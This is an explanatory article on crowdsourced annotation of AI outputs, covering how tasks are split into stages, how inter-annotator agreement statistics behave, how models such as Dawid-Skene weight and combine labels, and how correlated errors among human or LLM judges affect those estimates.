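# Crowdsourcing Human Judgements of AI Outputs: Splitting the Task and Reading Disagreement

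## How crowd labelling works and how agreement is measured

Crowdsourced judgement of AI outputs means paying many people, usually through an online platform, to label or rate what a model produces. Developers train models on these labels, and researchers use them to estimate how often a model is right. An annotator is anyone who labels an item. A crowd worker is an annotator who takes small paid tasks through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, usually without special training. The tasks are often small because someone has split up a larger one. A staged protocol is a task split into parts, called sub-tasks, where the output of one feeds the next.

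An example shows why it can help to split the task of judging an output. A model asked whether penguins are birds might reply that penguins live in the Arctic, that all birds lay eggs and penguins lay eggs, and that penguins are therefore birds. The claim about the Arctic is false, and the inference is invalid because crocodiles also lay eggs, but the conclusion is true.

Two annotators, Ana and Ben, are asked, "Is this answer good?" Ana looks at the conclusion and says yes. Ben notices the error about the Arctic and says no. Their labels differ, but they may not disagree about anything, since Ana would probably concede the point about the Arctic and Ben surely knows that penguins are birds. A third annotator, Carla, says no because of the statement about eggs. Her label matches Ben's, but she noticed a different fault and may have missed his. In whole-answer judging, each annotator gives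 one verdict on a complete output, and the verdict alone doesn't show which question each person answered.

### Repeated labels and gold questions

Any one crowd worker may be careless or mistaken, so the people who post tasks usually buy several labels per item and combine them using an aggregation rule. Majority vote is the typical choice, according to *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021), though alternatives such as giving better annotators more weight can recover the right answer when the majority is wrong. Voting is good at removing mistakes that differ from person to person. It helps much less with the penguin answer, where Ben and Carla outvote Ana and the resulting "no" doesn't show what to fix.

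The other standard safeguard is the gold question, an item with a known answer that the requester mixes into the work. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), workers checked whether descriptions matched images, and each batch of 58 checks had 3 gold questions scattered through it. The false descriptions were obviously wrong, such as "a very tall sailboat" beside a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker's rating was the share correct over the last 30 gold questions, so one mistake didn't lose anyone their pay. The researchers wrote 11,290 gold questions to stop people memorising them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that workers come to recognise and flag the questions when the pool is small. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that workers can also identify them collectively, and then save their attention for the gold questions.

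Judging model outputs makes gold questions harder to write, because many such judgements have no single correct label. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model an annotator who chooses the better of two responses. With probability $\theta$ the annotator pays attention, and otherwise flips a coin. If an attentive annotator would give the recorded answer with probability $p$, the chance of a match is

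$$\theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}.$$

When $p = 1$, a score of 85% on the gold questions implies $\theta = 0.7$. When attentive people split evenly, $p = 0.5$ and the expected score is 50% whatever $\theta$ is, so the question can't measure effort. This is why their first criterion is that a gold question should have a near-certain answer. Their second is that it should look like the ordinary items.

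Questions with near-certain answers tend to be easy. A worker who spots the sailboat has shown attention, but may still be unable to spot the faulty egg argument.

### Four ways to split the task

One way to split the task is by stage, with one person producing something and another checking it. For example, Carla could write a corrected version of the penguin answer and Ben could check her correction.

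A designer can also split a task by piece of the output, asking for a separate verdict on each sentence, claim or step. This piecewise judging would at least show that the problems are in the Arctic sentence and the final step. Another option is to split the task by question. Answering "Do penguins live in the Arctic?" takes factual knowledge, while answering "if all birds lay eggs and penguins lay eggs, must penguins be birds?" takes logic, so different people might answer them best. Finally, a designer can vary how much context annotators see. Someone who reads only the egg argument can't be influenced by the Arctic sentence, but also can't tell whether the argument answers the user's question.

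*Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (Gandhi and Strubell, 2026) defines a proper decomposition as a set of sub-tasks which, done in order, amount to doing the whole task. The paper's example is finding coreference chains, the sets of phrases in a text that refer to the same thing. One sub-task marks the phrases, and the next links each phrase to an earlier one. Part of the appeal is saving money, since each sub-task can go to the cheapest annotator who is adequate for it. When the task is judging quality, the sub-tasks are less certain to add up to the whole. An answer can consist entirely of true sentences and sound steps and still leave out what the user needed, and judging each sentence separately would not reveal the omission. Judging model outputs is also much more like validating annotations than producing them, and Gandhi and Strubell leave open how much splitting reduces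 the work of validation.

### An early example: Find-Fix-Verify

All four splits appear in a protocol that predates large language models. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, a Microsoft Word add-in that sent passages to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. By their rule of thumb, about 30% of workers' open-ended edits were poor. Some workers did the minimum, like one who inserted a single character in a paragraph full of errors. Others did far too much, like one who had to reword a phrase and left ten synonyms in the sentence.

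Find-Fix-Verify constrains both types. For shortening, it ran as follows:

1. Find: ten workers mark stretches of a paragraph that could be shorter. A stretch goes forward if at least 20% of them mark it.
2. Fix: five workers see the whole paragraph but can edit only the marked stretch. They rewrite it and vote on whether to cut it entirely.
3. Verify: five new workers pick out rewrites with bad language and rewrites that change the meaning. A majority vote removes the offenders, and nobody from the Fix stage may take part.

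Different people find and fix the problems because a worker doing the minimum would always pick the easiest problem to fix. Assigning a worker a particular passage gets the hard problems fixed and shows which edits address the same problem. Workers earned 8, 5 and 4 cents per task in the three stages, and an average paragraph cost $1.41.

Bernstein and colleagues examined 126 suggested rewrites and found 37 ungrammatical. Verify, the checking stage, removed 19 of those along with 15 grammatical rewrites. This modestly reduced the ungrammatical share, from 29% of all suggestions to about 20% of those that remained. On grammar alone, there were 33 mistakes with Verify, compared with 37 if every rewrite had been accepted. That comparison is a bit harsh, because voters were also judging style and meaning, so some of the 15 may have deserved removal. Losing one good rewrite also matters little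 when others remain. Voters also had to flag at least one rewrite on each criterion, which may have led them to reject some good ones.

Proofreading went better. Workers in the Find stage caught 33 of 49 errors in five texts, and workers in the later stages fixed 29 of those. The other 16 went uncorrected because no one in the later stages was looking for them. Splitting the work by piece also caused a problem in one technical sentence, where two workers made cuts without knowing about each other's and the results didn't fit together.

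These tests ran only the staged version, with no comparison group doing the same job in one step for the same money. They show that the protocol can produce usable edits from noisy workers, but not how much splitting the task contributed.

### Measuring agreement

Most edits and labels can't be checked against a known correct answer, so researchers measure inter-annotator agreement instead, which is the extent to which annotators give the same label to the same item. The measured agreement depends heavily on the choice of statistic.

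Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 100 steps from a model's reasoning chains, the written steps that lead to its answers. Both say "correct" on 90 steps. Ana alone says "incorrect" on 5, and Ben alone says "incorrect" on 5 others. Percent agreement, the share of items with matching labels, is 0.90.

That looks fine. But each of them says "correct" 95% of the time, and two people who did that at random would often coincide. They would both say "correct" on $0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025$ of the steps and both say "incorrect" on $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, for an expected agreement of 0.905. Cohen's kappa compares observed agreement $P_o$ with this expected agreement $P_e$:

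$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so Ana and Ben agree very slightly less than they would by chance.

Randolph's kappa uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement differently. It ignores how often people used each label and assumes that annotators labelling at random would choose each label equally often, so with two labels $P_e = 0.5$ and the result is $(0.90 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.80$. However, adding labels that nobody uses raises the value, a flaw that Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe for an older coefficient built on the same assumption. If Ana and Ben were also offered the label "unsure" and neither ever used it, their value would rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

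Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It divides the amount that annotators actually disagreed, $D_o$, by the amount that chance alone would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1, so $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$. The chance figure comes from pooling all the annotators' labels. Alpha handles more than two annotators and missing labels. It can also give partial credit, which matters for coreference chains, where two annotators may link almost the same set of phrases. Somebody has to decide how far apart two sets are, though, and Artstein and Poesio warn that different distance measures give different alphas for the same data. On their derivation, alpha is not exactly equivalent to Cohen's kappa even when two annotators label every item with plain categories, because kappa keeps each annotator's label frequencies separate. James (2026) is therefore not quite right to call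 the two equivalent in that case in *Counting on Consensus*, though the difference for Ana and Ben is tiny (−0.047 against −0.053).

Here are the same statistics for a second set of 100 steps. The two annotators again disagree on ten of them, but the labels are balanced.

| Statistic | 90 steps both "correct", 0 both "incorrect" | 45 steps both "correct", 45 both "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
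| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Lopsided labels are common in work on model outputs because most of the outputs are fine. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked samples from an automated pipeline and judged the great majority correct. Kappa was exactly 0.000 on some subsets, as it must be when one annotator gives every item the same label and the other does not. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated nearly every item 4 or 5, and kappa varied widely, sometimes falling below zero. The same study got a weighted kappa of 0.91 on a citation count, where the values were well spread. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses language models as raters and reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because of lopsided labels.

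These papers treat the low values largely as an artefact, and some researchers use a different statistic to avoid it. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) added Randolph's kappa for this reason and found that it and alpha seemed to disagree. Artstein and Poesio argue instead that when one label dominates, the test of reliability is whether annotators agree on the rare one. They show that kappa then roughly equals the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. For Ana and Ben that share is zero, because Ben flagged none of the five steps that Ana flagged as incorrect.

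The low kappa seems right for anyone looking for faulty steps. Ana and Ben flagged ten steps between them and none in common, which the raw agreement of 0.90 hides. The raw figure is less misleading for someone who only wants to know roughly what fraction of steps are fine. But a few labels can change kappa a lot here. If Ana had also flagged one of Ben's steps and Ben one of hers, changing two of the 200 labels, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.29. A value that depends on so few items needs a confidence interval, which James recommends reporting in any case.

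Splitting a task changes the label balance. If 5% of steps are wrong, independently of one another, about 40% of ten-step answers contain at least one wrong step. Two annotators with 90% raw agreement would then have a kappa of about 0.79 on whole answers and −0.05 on single steps, if each marks 40% of answers as flawed and 5% of steps as wrong. Kappa falls because the label balance has changed, even though the annotators are just as careful. So agreement figures from different studies can't be compared without knowing the statistic and the label balance, and the usual cut-offs don't solve this problem. Many computational linguists treat 0.8 as good and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions, but Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art".

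### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics measure reliability (whether another annotator would give the same label), not validity (whether the label is right). Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary for showing validity but not sufficient, because two people can share a prejudice. Ana and Ben both know that penguins are birds, so both might accept the egg argument and agree perfectly on the wrong label.

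Agreement is evidence of reliability only if the annotators worked independently. Letting them confer first spoils the measurement. So does using long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know what the project is looking for rather than because the written instructions are clear. Gandhi and Strubell add that two language models with similar training data can share biases, which inflates their agreement. They also cite Bayerl and Paul's finding that experts agree with each other about as much as non-experts do, while mixed groups agree less. A crowd can therefore be very consistent and still give different labels than specialists would.

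Low agreement is just as ambiguous. It may come from careless work or vague instructions, but James points out that it can also reflect ambiguity in the item or differences in how people interpret it. Disagreement of the latter kind is label variation rather than error, and no agreement coefficient can distinguish the two.

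## What mathematical models say about splitting tasks and combining labels

Agreement statistics don't show how often a combined verdict will be right. Mathematical models can estimate this, but only by assuming something about how people make mistakes.

### How errors add up across steps

Suppose Ana checks ten-step reasoning chains in which every step is sound, and she has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each step. If her errors on different steps are independent, the chance that she flags nothing in a chain is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so she would reject about 40% of these sound chains.

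Now suppose three independent annotators check every step, and a step counts as flawed only if at least two of them flag it. The chance of two or more wrong flags on a sound step is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725,$$

so the whole chain passes with probability $0.99275^{10} \approx 0.93$. The price is thirty step verdicts instead of ten.

Voting helps much less with common mistakes. If each annotator misses a flawed step 30% of the time, a majority of three still misses it with probability $3(0.3)^2(0.7) + (0.3)^3 = 0.216$. If each annotator misses it 60% of the time, which is plausible for something like the egg argument, the majority misses it 65% of the time, more often than a single annotator would.

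The table applies the 5% and 30% error rates to two ten-step chains, one with no flawed steps and one with a single flawed step.

| Rule for flagging a step | Sound chain passes | Chain with one flawed step passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone flags it | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| At least two of three annotators flag it | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| At least one of three annotators flags it | 0.21 | 0.007 |

Ana alone stops slightly more flawed chains than the majority does, because she wrongly flags so many sound steps. About 11% of the time, she misses the real flaw but rejects the chain anyway because of some other step. Her final verdict is then correct, but a developer who trains a model on her step labels would teach it two mistakes.

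The multiplication is correct only if errors are spread evenly over chains. If Ana makes no errors on half of her chains and has a 10% error rate on the other half, perhaps because she gets tired, her average is still 5%, but 67% of sound chains now pass.

None of this shows that piecewise judging is worse than whole-answer judging. That depends on how often someone giving one verdict on the whole chain would wrongly reject a sound one, which only an experiment can measure. If the rate is above 40%, Ana's method passes more sound chains than a whole-chain judge would. If it is below 7%, even the three-way vote passes fewer. The calculation also assumes that every flaw is in a step an annotator could point to, which isn't true of all bad arguments.

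### When annotators share a misreading

Voting works because annotators make different mistakes. Suppose instead that one in five flawed steps resembles the egg argument, and that every annotator accepts those steps. On the other flawed steps, each annotator independently misses the flaw 12.5% of the time. Each annotator still misses 30% of flaws overall, since $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.3$.

With three annotators, the shared misreading only slightly raises the share of flaws the majority misses, from 21.6% to 23.4%. With 25 annotators, the majority would miss fewer than 2% of flaws if their errors were independent, but with the shared misreading it can never miss fewer than 20%. So a requester could run a pilot with three annotators, see nothing unusual, and then pay for twenty more who add very little.

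Shared misreadings also undo the gain on sound chains. If half of the wrong flags come from a misreading that all three annotators share, a sound chain passes 76% of the time instead of 93%. If all of the wrong flags come from shared misreadings, the pass rate falls back to 60%.

People do share blind spots. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, mention a collection of texts in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. For language models there are now measurements. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten LLM judges (five small open models, each with two styles of prompt) pick the better of two responses. They compared each choice with a reference label and calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ was 0.206. They convert this to an effective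 number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5.$$

The average of the ten votes is therefore about as noisy as the average of 3.5 independent votes. This matters for significance tests. In simulated comparisons of 100 response pairs each, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. The 3.5 figure doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and it doesn't mean that three or four of the judges could replace all ten.

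Stronger judges had more strongly correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but Hossain and colleagues measured 93.3%. On a set of safety comparisons, the three averaged 71% and their majority vote got 68%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that its panel was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes and that the best single judge beat the panel.

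An "error" here is any departure from the reference label, even if that label is wrong. When judges are right 92% of the time, a few bad reference labels could account for much of the overlap, because good judges would all disagree with them. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels at random and found little change in the correlation among the ten open-model judges. But random flips are unlike reference labels that are wrong in ways a good judge would notice.

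### A formula for when to split

The arithmetic so far takes the error rate per step as given, whereas the point of splitting is often to make each question easier. Gandhi and Strubell try to work out when splitting reduces the work. They call the work *inferential load*, and for a task divided into sub-tasks $t_1, \dots, t_k$ they define it as

$$\text{Load} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \Big( w_{c}\,\text{Centers}(t_j) + w_o\,\text{Output}(t_j) + w_i\,\text{Input}(t_j) + w_m\,\text{Map}(t_j) \Big).$$

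- *Centers* counts the new entities an annotator has to identify, such as each new person in a text. Entities that an earlier sub-task has passed on don't count.
- *Output* is the number of different annotations that the annotator could give.
- *Input* is the amount of material to read.
- *Map* is the number of categories to hold in mind.

The weights $w$ describe how much each kind of work adds to a particular annotator's load, so they differ between a person and a language model. Splitting is worthwhile when the sub-tasks' total load is no greater than the load of the whole task.

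The paper's first example is labelling the names of people and places in text such as "Ana Lima moved to Porto". This text has 15 possible spans (runs of one or more consecutive words), and an annotator could call each one a person, a place or not a name, so there are $3^{15}$ possible outputs, about 14 million. In the split version, the annotator first clicks on one character of each name and picks its category. In a second sub-task, an annotator marks where each name begins and ends. The numbers of possible outputs from the two stages add instead of multiplying, because the positions are fixed before anyone marks the boundaries.

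Splitting the task doesn't reduce the number of possible outputs for these five words. Gandhi and Strubell count three options for every character in the clicking stage, so 23 characters give $3^{23}$ outputs, about 94 billion. Splitting does reduce the number for texts longer than about a dozen words. A hundred English words contain 5,050 possible spans but only about 600 characters, so splitting cuts the count from $3^{5050}$ to roughly $3^{600}$. The paper's proof that the split version has fewer outputs assumes that there are more possible spans than categories, but it needs there to be more possible spans than characters.

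The huge totals also include many labellings that make no sense, such as one where "Ana Lima" and "Lima moved" are both names. If names can't overlap, the five words have only 571 possible labellings. Clicking on words instead of characters then gives $3^5 = 243$ outputs, plus a few for the boundaries. Splitting still reduces the number of outputs, but only by a factor of about two. Gandhi and Strubell acknowledge that they don't separate valid annotations from reasonable ones, and the size of the reduction depends heavily on which are counted.

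### When splitting goes too far

Their example of excessive splitting also uses names. As before, one sub-task marks the positions and another marks the boundaries, but the categories now come last, as a series of yes/no questions such as "Is this a person?" and "Is it a place?" With 20 names and 10 categories, 20 choices become 200 questions. The *Map* term rises from 10 to 400, because each question has two options, and the annotator has to look at each name ten times. If reading takes this annotator a lot of effort, the undivided task takes less effort overall.

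Judging a reasoning chain could easily run into the same problem. To judge step 7, an annotator usually has to read steps 1 to 6. If ten people each judge one step of a ten-step chain, they read 55 steps in total, while one person judging the whole chain reads 10. Asking about five criteria separately could multiply the reading again.

Gandhi and Strubell didn't test the excessive split. They argue that when the annotation is complex, the added effort of repeated reading will seldom outweigh the benefit of a smaller output space. But they don't estimate the weights, and with output counts as large as $3^{5050}$ the answer depends almost entirely on $w_o$. The evidence they cite about language models is mixed. Zhou and colleagues got better results by extracting one category of name at a time, but Zaratiana and colleagues found that a separate pass for each label was less efficient and worked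 less well than a single pass.

They did measure time in earlier work, where marking the phrases in a text was almost twice as fast as doing the full coreference task. Marking phrases is only part of that task, so we would expect it to be faster. Splitting the task saves annotators time if a model can do one of the parts. That seems possible for names, since a model could learn to mark their boundaries from as few as 100 to 200 example sentences. The case for splitting therefore depends at least as much on handing over the easy parts as on making the work easier.

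Their procedure for handing out the parts works as follows:

1. Experts label a small sample of the data.
2. Each candidate annotator, human or model, tries each sub-task on that sample.
3. Each sub-task goes to the cheapest candidate whose score clears a minimum.
4. If the total exceeds the budget, the procedure looks for pairs in which a strong annotator can train a cheaper one, by labelling examples or writing instructions.

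The last stage chooses the combination with the highest total score that the budget allows. It assumes that the trained annotator will be as good as its teacher, which is optimistic. It also adds up the scores of the sub-tasks, even though an early mistake can ruin the later work. Gandhi and Strubell recognise the danger of such cascading errors, which also affected *Soylent*, and recommend putting the strongest annotators on the stage that identifies the entities.

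### Weighting annotators by their error rates

Majority voting weights all annotators equally, even when some are much better than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in patient records, where doctors can record a patient's answer wrongly and the true answer is unknown.

In their model, every item has one true label, which is latent (nobody observes it). Each label has a prevalence, the share of items that truly have that label. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that annotator gives each label when the true label is "flawed" and when it is "sound".

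The matrix holds more information than a single accuracy score. An overcautious annotator might flag 95% of flawed steps and also 50% of sound ones. A flag from this annotator is weak evidence that a step is flawed, but a "sound" label is strong evidence that it is sound, because the annotator gives that label ten times as often to sound steps as to flawed ones. Someone who flags half of all steps regardless of quality has the same probabilities in both rows, so the model gives that person's labels no weight.

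Here is one item worked through. Ana, who is 90% accurate, says that a step is flawed. Ben and Carla, who are 60% accurate, say that it is sound. Before anyone looks, flawed and sound are equally likely. The probability that the step is flawed and the three give these labels is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.072,$$

and the probability that it is sound and they give the same labels is

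$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018.$$

The posterior probability of "flawed", meaning its probability given the labels, is $0.072/(0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8$. Under the model, Ana's label is therefore more likely to be correct than the majority's. This result depends on the even starting odds. If only 5% of steps are flawed, the same labels give a posterior of 0.17, so the majority's label is more likely to be correct.

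The accuracies have to come from somewhere, and Dawid and Skene estimate them from the labels themselves by expectation-maximisation, or EM:

1. Guess the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out the prevalences and each annotator's confusion matrix.
3. Use these to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item, as in the example.
4. Repeat the last two steps, using the probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the numbers settle.

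This sounds circular, but agreement between annotators does contain information about their accuracy. Suppose each annotator is equally accurate on sound and flawed steps. If $a_{ij}$ is how often annotators $i$ and $j$ agree, and $p_i$ is the accuracy of annotator $i$, then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

Ana would agree with Ben on 58% of steps and with Carla on the same share, while Ben and Carla would agree with each other on 52%. Those three figures give $(2p_{\text{Ana}} - 1)^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so Ana's accuracy is 90%. The same figures also fit a solution in which Ana is right 10% of the time and Ben and Carla 40%, with every true label reversed. Starting EM from the majority vote steers it away from that solution, as long as most people are right more often than not.

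Passonneau and Carpenter tried the model on a large scale, paying 228 Mechanical Turk workers to choose the dictionary meaning of 45 words in about a thousand sentences each. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence, and each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for a single label from trained students. For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave 80% of the final labels a probability above 0.99, although the trained students had often agreed poorly on the same words. These probabilities are the model's own estimates and would be too high if the workers shared misreadings.

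### STABLEVAL, a current use

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid-Skene model to rank AI systems. It gives each response partial credit based on the probability of each label, rather than picking the likelier label, and averages these credits to score each system. If the step in the example above were a response worth 1 point when sound and 0 when flawed, it would get 1 under a majority vote, 0 under the likelier label, and 0.2 under STABLEVAL.

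A good ranking shouldn't change much when different annotators do the work. Bonagiri and colleagues tested for this by repeatedly dropping some annotators at random and ranking the systems again. The last three columns of the table show the standard deviation of a system's rank across these repeats, so lower numbers mean a steadier ranking.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Responses | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
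|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 960 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 2 | 8 | 2,894 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 953 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 39 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL did best on one dataset and worst on another, MSLR. The MSLR result is understandable, because two annotators and 39 responses aren't enough to estimate an annotator's confusion matrix. On the other two datasets, every method ranked the systems in the same order every time, which isn't very informative with only two systems to rank.

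The MT-Bench result also has a problem, because its labels come from comparisons. The original annotators compared two responses and chose a winner, and Bonagiri and colleagues turned a win into "correct", a tie into "partial" and a loss into "incorrect". A decent response can beat a weak rival and lose to a strong one, so two annotators could judge perfectly and still give it opposite labels. The model would count this as unreliability. Bonagiri and colleagues tried six ways of converting the comparisons and found that only the top two systems ever swapped places, but all six have this problem.

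STABLEVAL was also tested in simulations where the true labels were known. With 40% of annotators deliberately giving wrong answers, its scores had a mean squared error of 0.0055, compared with 0.0084 for majority vote and 0.0035 for ordinary Dawid-Skene. With only three labels per item, STABLEVAL had a larger error than majority vote (0.0057 against 0.0048). As the number of labels per item varied, its stability matched that of ordinary Dawid-Skene to three decimal places. The simulations support modelling annotators' error rates, but the partial credit seems to add little.

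Stability is also a fairly weak thing to ask for. Ranking systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out the assumptions of the Dawid-Skene model. Each annotator behaves the same way throughout, and annotators' errors are independent given the true label. An item affects the labels only through its true label, so items with the same true label are equally hard. The model implies, for example, that an annotator is as likely to miss the egg argument as an obvious arithmetic slip.

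If errors aren't independent, the agreement formula can rate the best annotator as the worst. Suppose Ana is still 90% accurate and Ben and Carla 60%, but Ben and Carla share misreadings, so they agree with each other on 80% of steps instead of 52%. Each still agrees with Ana on 58%. The formula then gives an accuracy of 60% for Ana and 89% for Ben and Carla.

When Ana then says "flawed" and the other two say "sound", the model gives "flawed" a probability of 2%. Allowing for the shared misreadings, the correct probability is 84%. More labels from the same three people wouldn't help, because when sound and flawed steps are equally common, the wrong accuracies reproduce every pattern in the labels exactly. Only outside information, such as a set of gold questions, could show that Ana was right.

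This is a real worry when the annotators are language models. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to merge the labels of two LLM classifiers, treating their errors as independent. The estimation did start from 400 human gold labels, but it would have needed something similar anyway, since two annotators give only one agreement rate from which to work out two accuracies.

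Newer methods try to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) includes correlations between pairs of judges. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors that affect all the judges, such as a bias towards long answers. *JABER* (2026) allows for two explanations when judges agree, that the label is right and that the judges share a bias, and updates both as new judgements come in. It isn't clear how often the added complexity improves results. Hossain and colleagues built a selector that used 100 human-labelled examples to choose between majority voting and more specialised rules, and it chose majority voting on each of eight factuality datasets.

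### What happens to a sincere minority

The assumption of one true label causes a different problem when an item has no single right answer. In Passonneau and Carpenter's data for the verb "meet", the trained students often chose the meaning "fill or meet a want or need" where most of the crowd chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary dropped the crowd's choice. The two definitions were so close that there was probably no right answer, but under the model, at least one group must be mistaken.

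The stakes are higher when people hold different views. Suppose annotators judge whether a model's jokes are offensive. A fifth of them, including Dana, are offended by some jokes that the others find harmless, and the two groups differ on 40% of the jokes. Dana reads carefully and always reports what she thinks.

Because each joke can have only one true label, the model will usually settle on the larger group's answer. Dana matches it 60% of the time, so the model gives her an accuracy of 60%, the same as a careless annotator. Now take a joke that Dana calls offensive and four people from the larger group call harmless. If those four have estimated accuracies of 90% and the starting odds are even, the odds that the joke is offensive are

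$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^4 \approx 0.0002.$$

In the raw votes, one person in five objected to the joke, but the model gives a probability of more than 99.9% that it is harmless. If the groups differed on more than half of the jokes, Dana's estimated accuracy would fall below 50%, and the model would count her "offensive" votes as evidence that a joke was harmless.

STABLEVAL's partial credit doesn't fix this, because its probabilities represent uncertainty about which label is true rather than the share of people who hold each view. Bonagiri and colleagues themselves warn that methods like theirs could obscure genuine minority perspectives.

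Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, measured the effect in a simulation with 500 items, five labels per item, and 150 annotators split 80/20 into a majority and a minority. The two groups had different true opinions on some items. Dawid-Skene, majority voting and three other methods recovered the majority's opinions well, but got worse at recovering the minority's as the share of these divisive items grew.

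Their own model, NUTMEG, allows each group of annotators its own true label. It therefore treats annotators as careless if they disagree with everyone, but not if the rest of their group shares their view. In the simulation it recovered both groups' opinions, although less accurately for the minority, which had a quarter as much data. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a model similar to Dawid-Skene.

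The simulation favours NUTMEG somewhat, because Ivey and colleagues generated the data under the assumption that everyone in a group shares one opinion. The method also requires data on who belongs to which group, so it would help Dana if the requester had recorded what sets her group apart. It wouldn't help someone like Carla if she were the only one to notice that crocodiles also lay eggs. Both NUTMEG and Dawid-Skene would give her objection extra weight only if she had agreed with the other annotators often enough on the other items.

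## A staged protocol in full: linking phrases and marking image regions

The models so far leave out many practical decisions, such as who breaks a tie and when an item goes back to an earlier stage. *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) explains how these decisions were made for a large dataset. The researchers started with 31,783 photographs, mainly of people and animals, each with five captions. They wanted to record which phrases in the captions refer to the same thing, and where that thing is in the photograph. Such data can be used to test whether a model connects the words "an orange hat" with the right part of a picture.

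Building a coreference chain from scratch is difficult and error-prone, so Plummer and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers six sub-tasks:

| Stage | Sub-task | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Linking phrases | Coreference link | Says whether two phrases refer to the same thing |
| Linking phrases | Chain verification | Says whether all the phrases in a chain refer to the same thing |
| Marking regions | Box requirement | Says whether a phrase needs a box at all |
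| Marking regions | Box drawing | Draws one new box, or says that none is missing |
| Marking regions | Box quality | Accepts or rejects a new box |
| Marking regions | Box coverage | Says whether every necessary box is there |

A box is a rectangle drawn tightly around an object. Linking comes first because each chain of linked phrases then needs only one set of boxes. The finished dataset has 513,644 phrases in 244,035 chains, with 275,775 boxes.

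### How transitivity saves questions

Software picks out the noun phrases before any worker sees the captions. One photograph shows a newly married couple with their cake. Two of its captions each mention a bride and a groom, a third mentions a couple, and a fourth mentions a man and a woman. That makes seven phrases about people and 21 possible pairs.

Plummer and colleagues assume that two phrases in the same caption never refer to the same thing, which leaves 18 pairs. They also sort phrases into eight broad types, such as people and clothing, and assume that phrases of different types never match, so workers don't have to compare the bride with the cake.

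Transitivity removes more questions. If the bride in one caption is the bride in another, and the second bride is the woman in a third, then the first bride is also the woman. A "no" carries over too. If the two brides are the same person and one of them isn't the groom, the other isn't either. So workers only need to compare a new phrase with one phrase from each existing chain.

| Caption | New phrase | Existing chains | Questions | Result |
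|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bride, groom | none | 0 | Two new chains |
| 2 | bride | bride, groom | 2 | Joins the bride |
| 2 | groom | bride, groom | 2 | Joins the groom |
| 3 | couple | bride, groom | 2 | New chain |
| 4 | man | bride, groom, couple | 3 | Joins the groom |
| 4 | woman | bride, groom, couple | 3 | Joins the bride |

Twelve questions settle all 18 pairs. "Couple" gets its own chain because linked phrases have to refer to exactly the same set of people.

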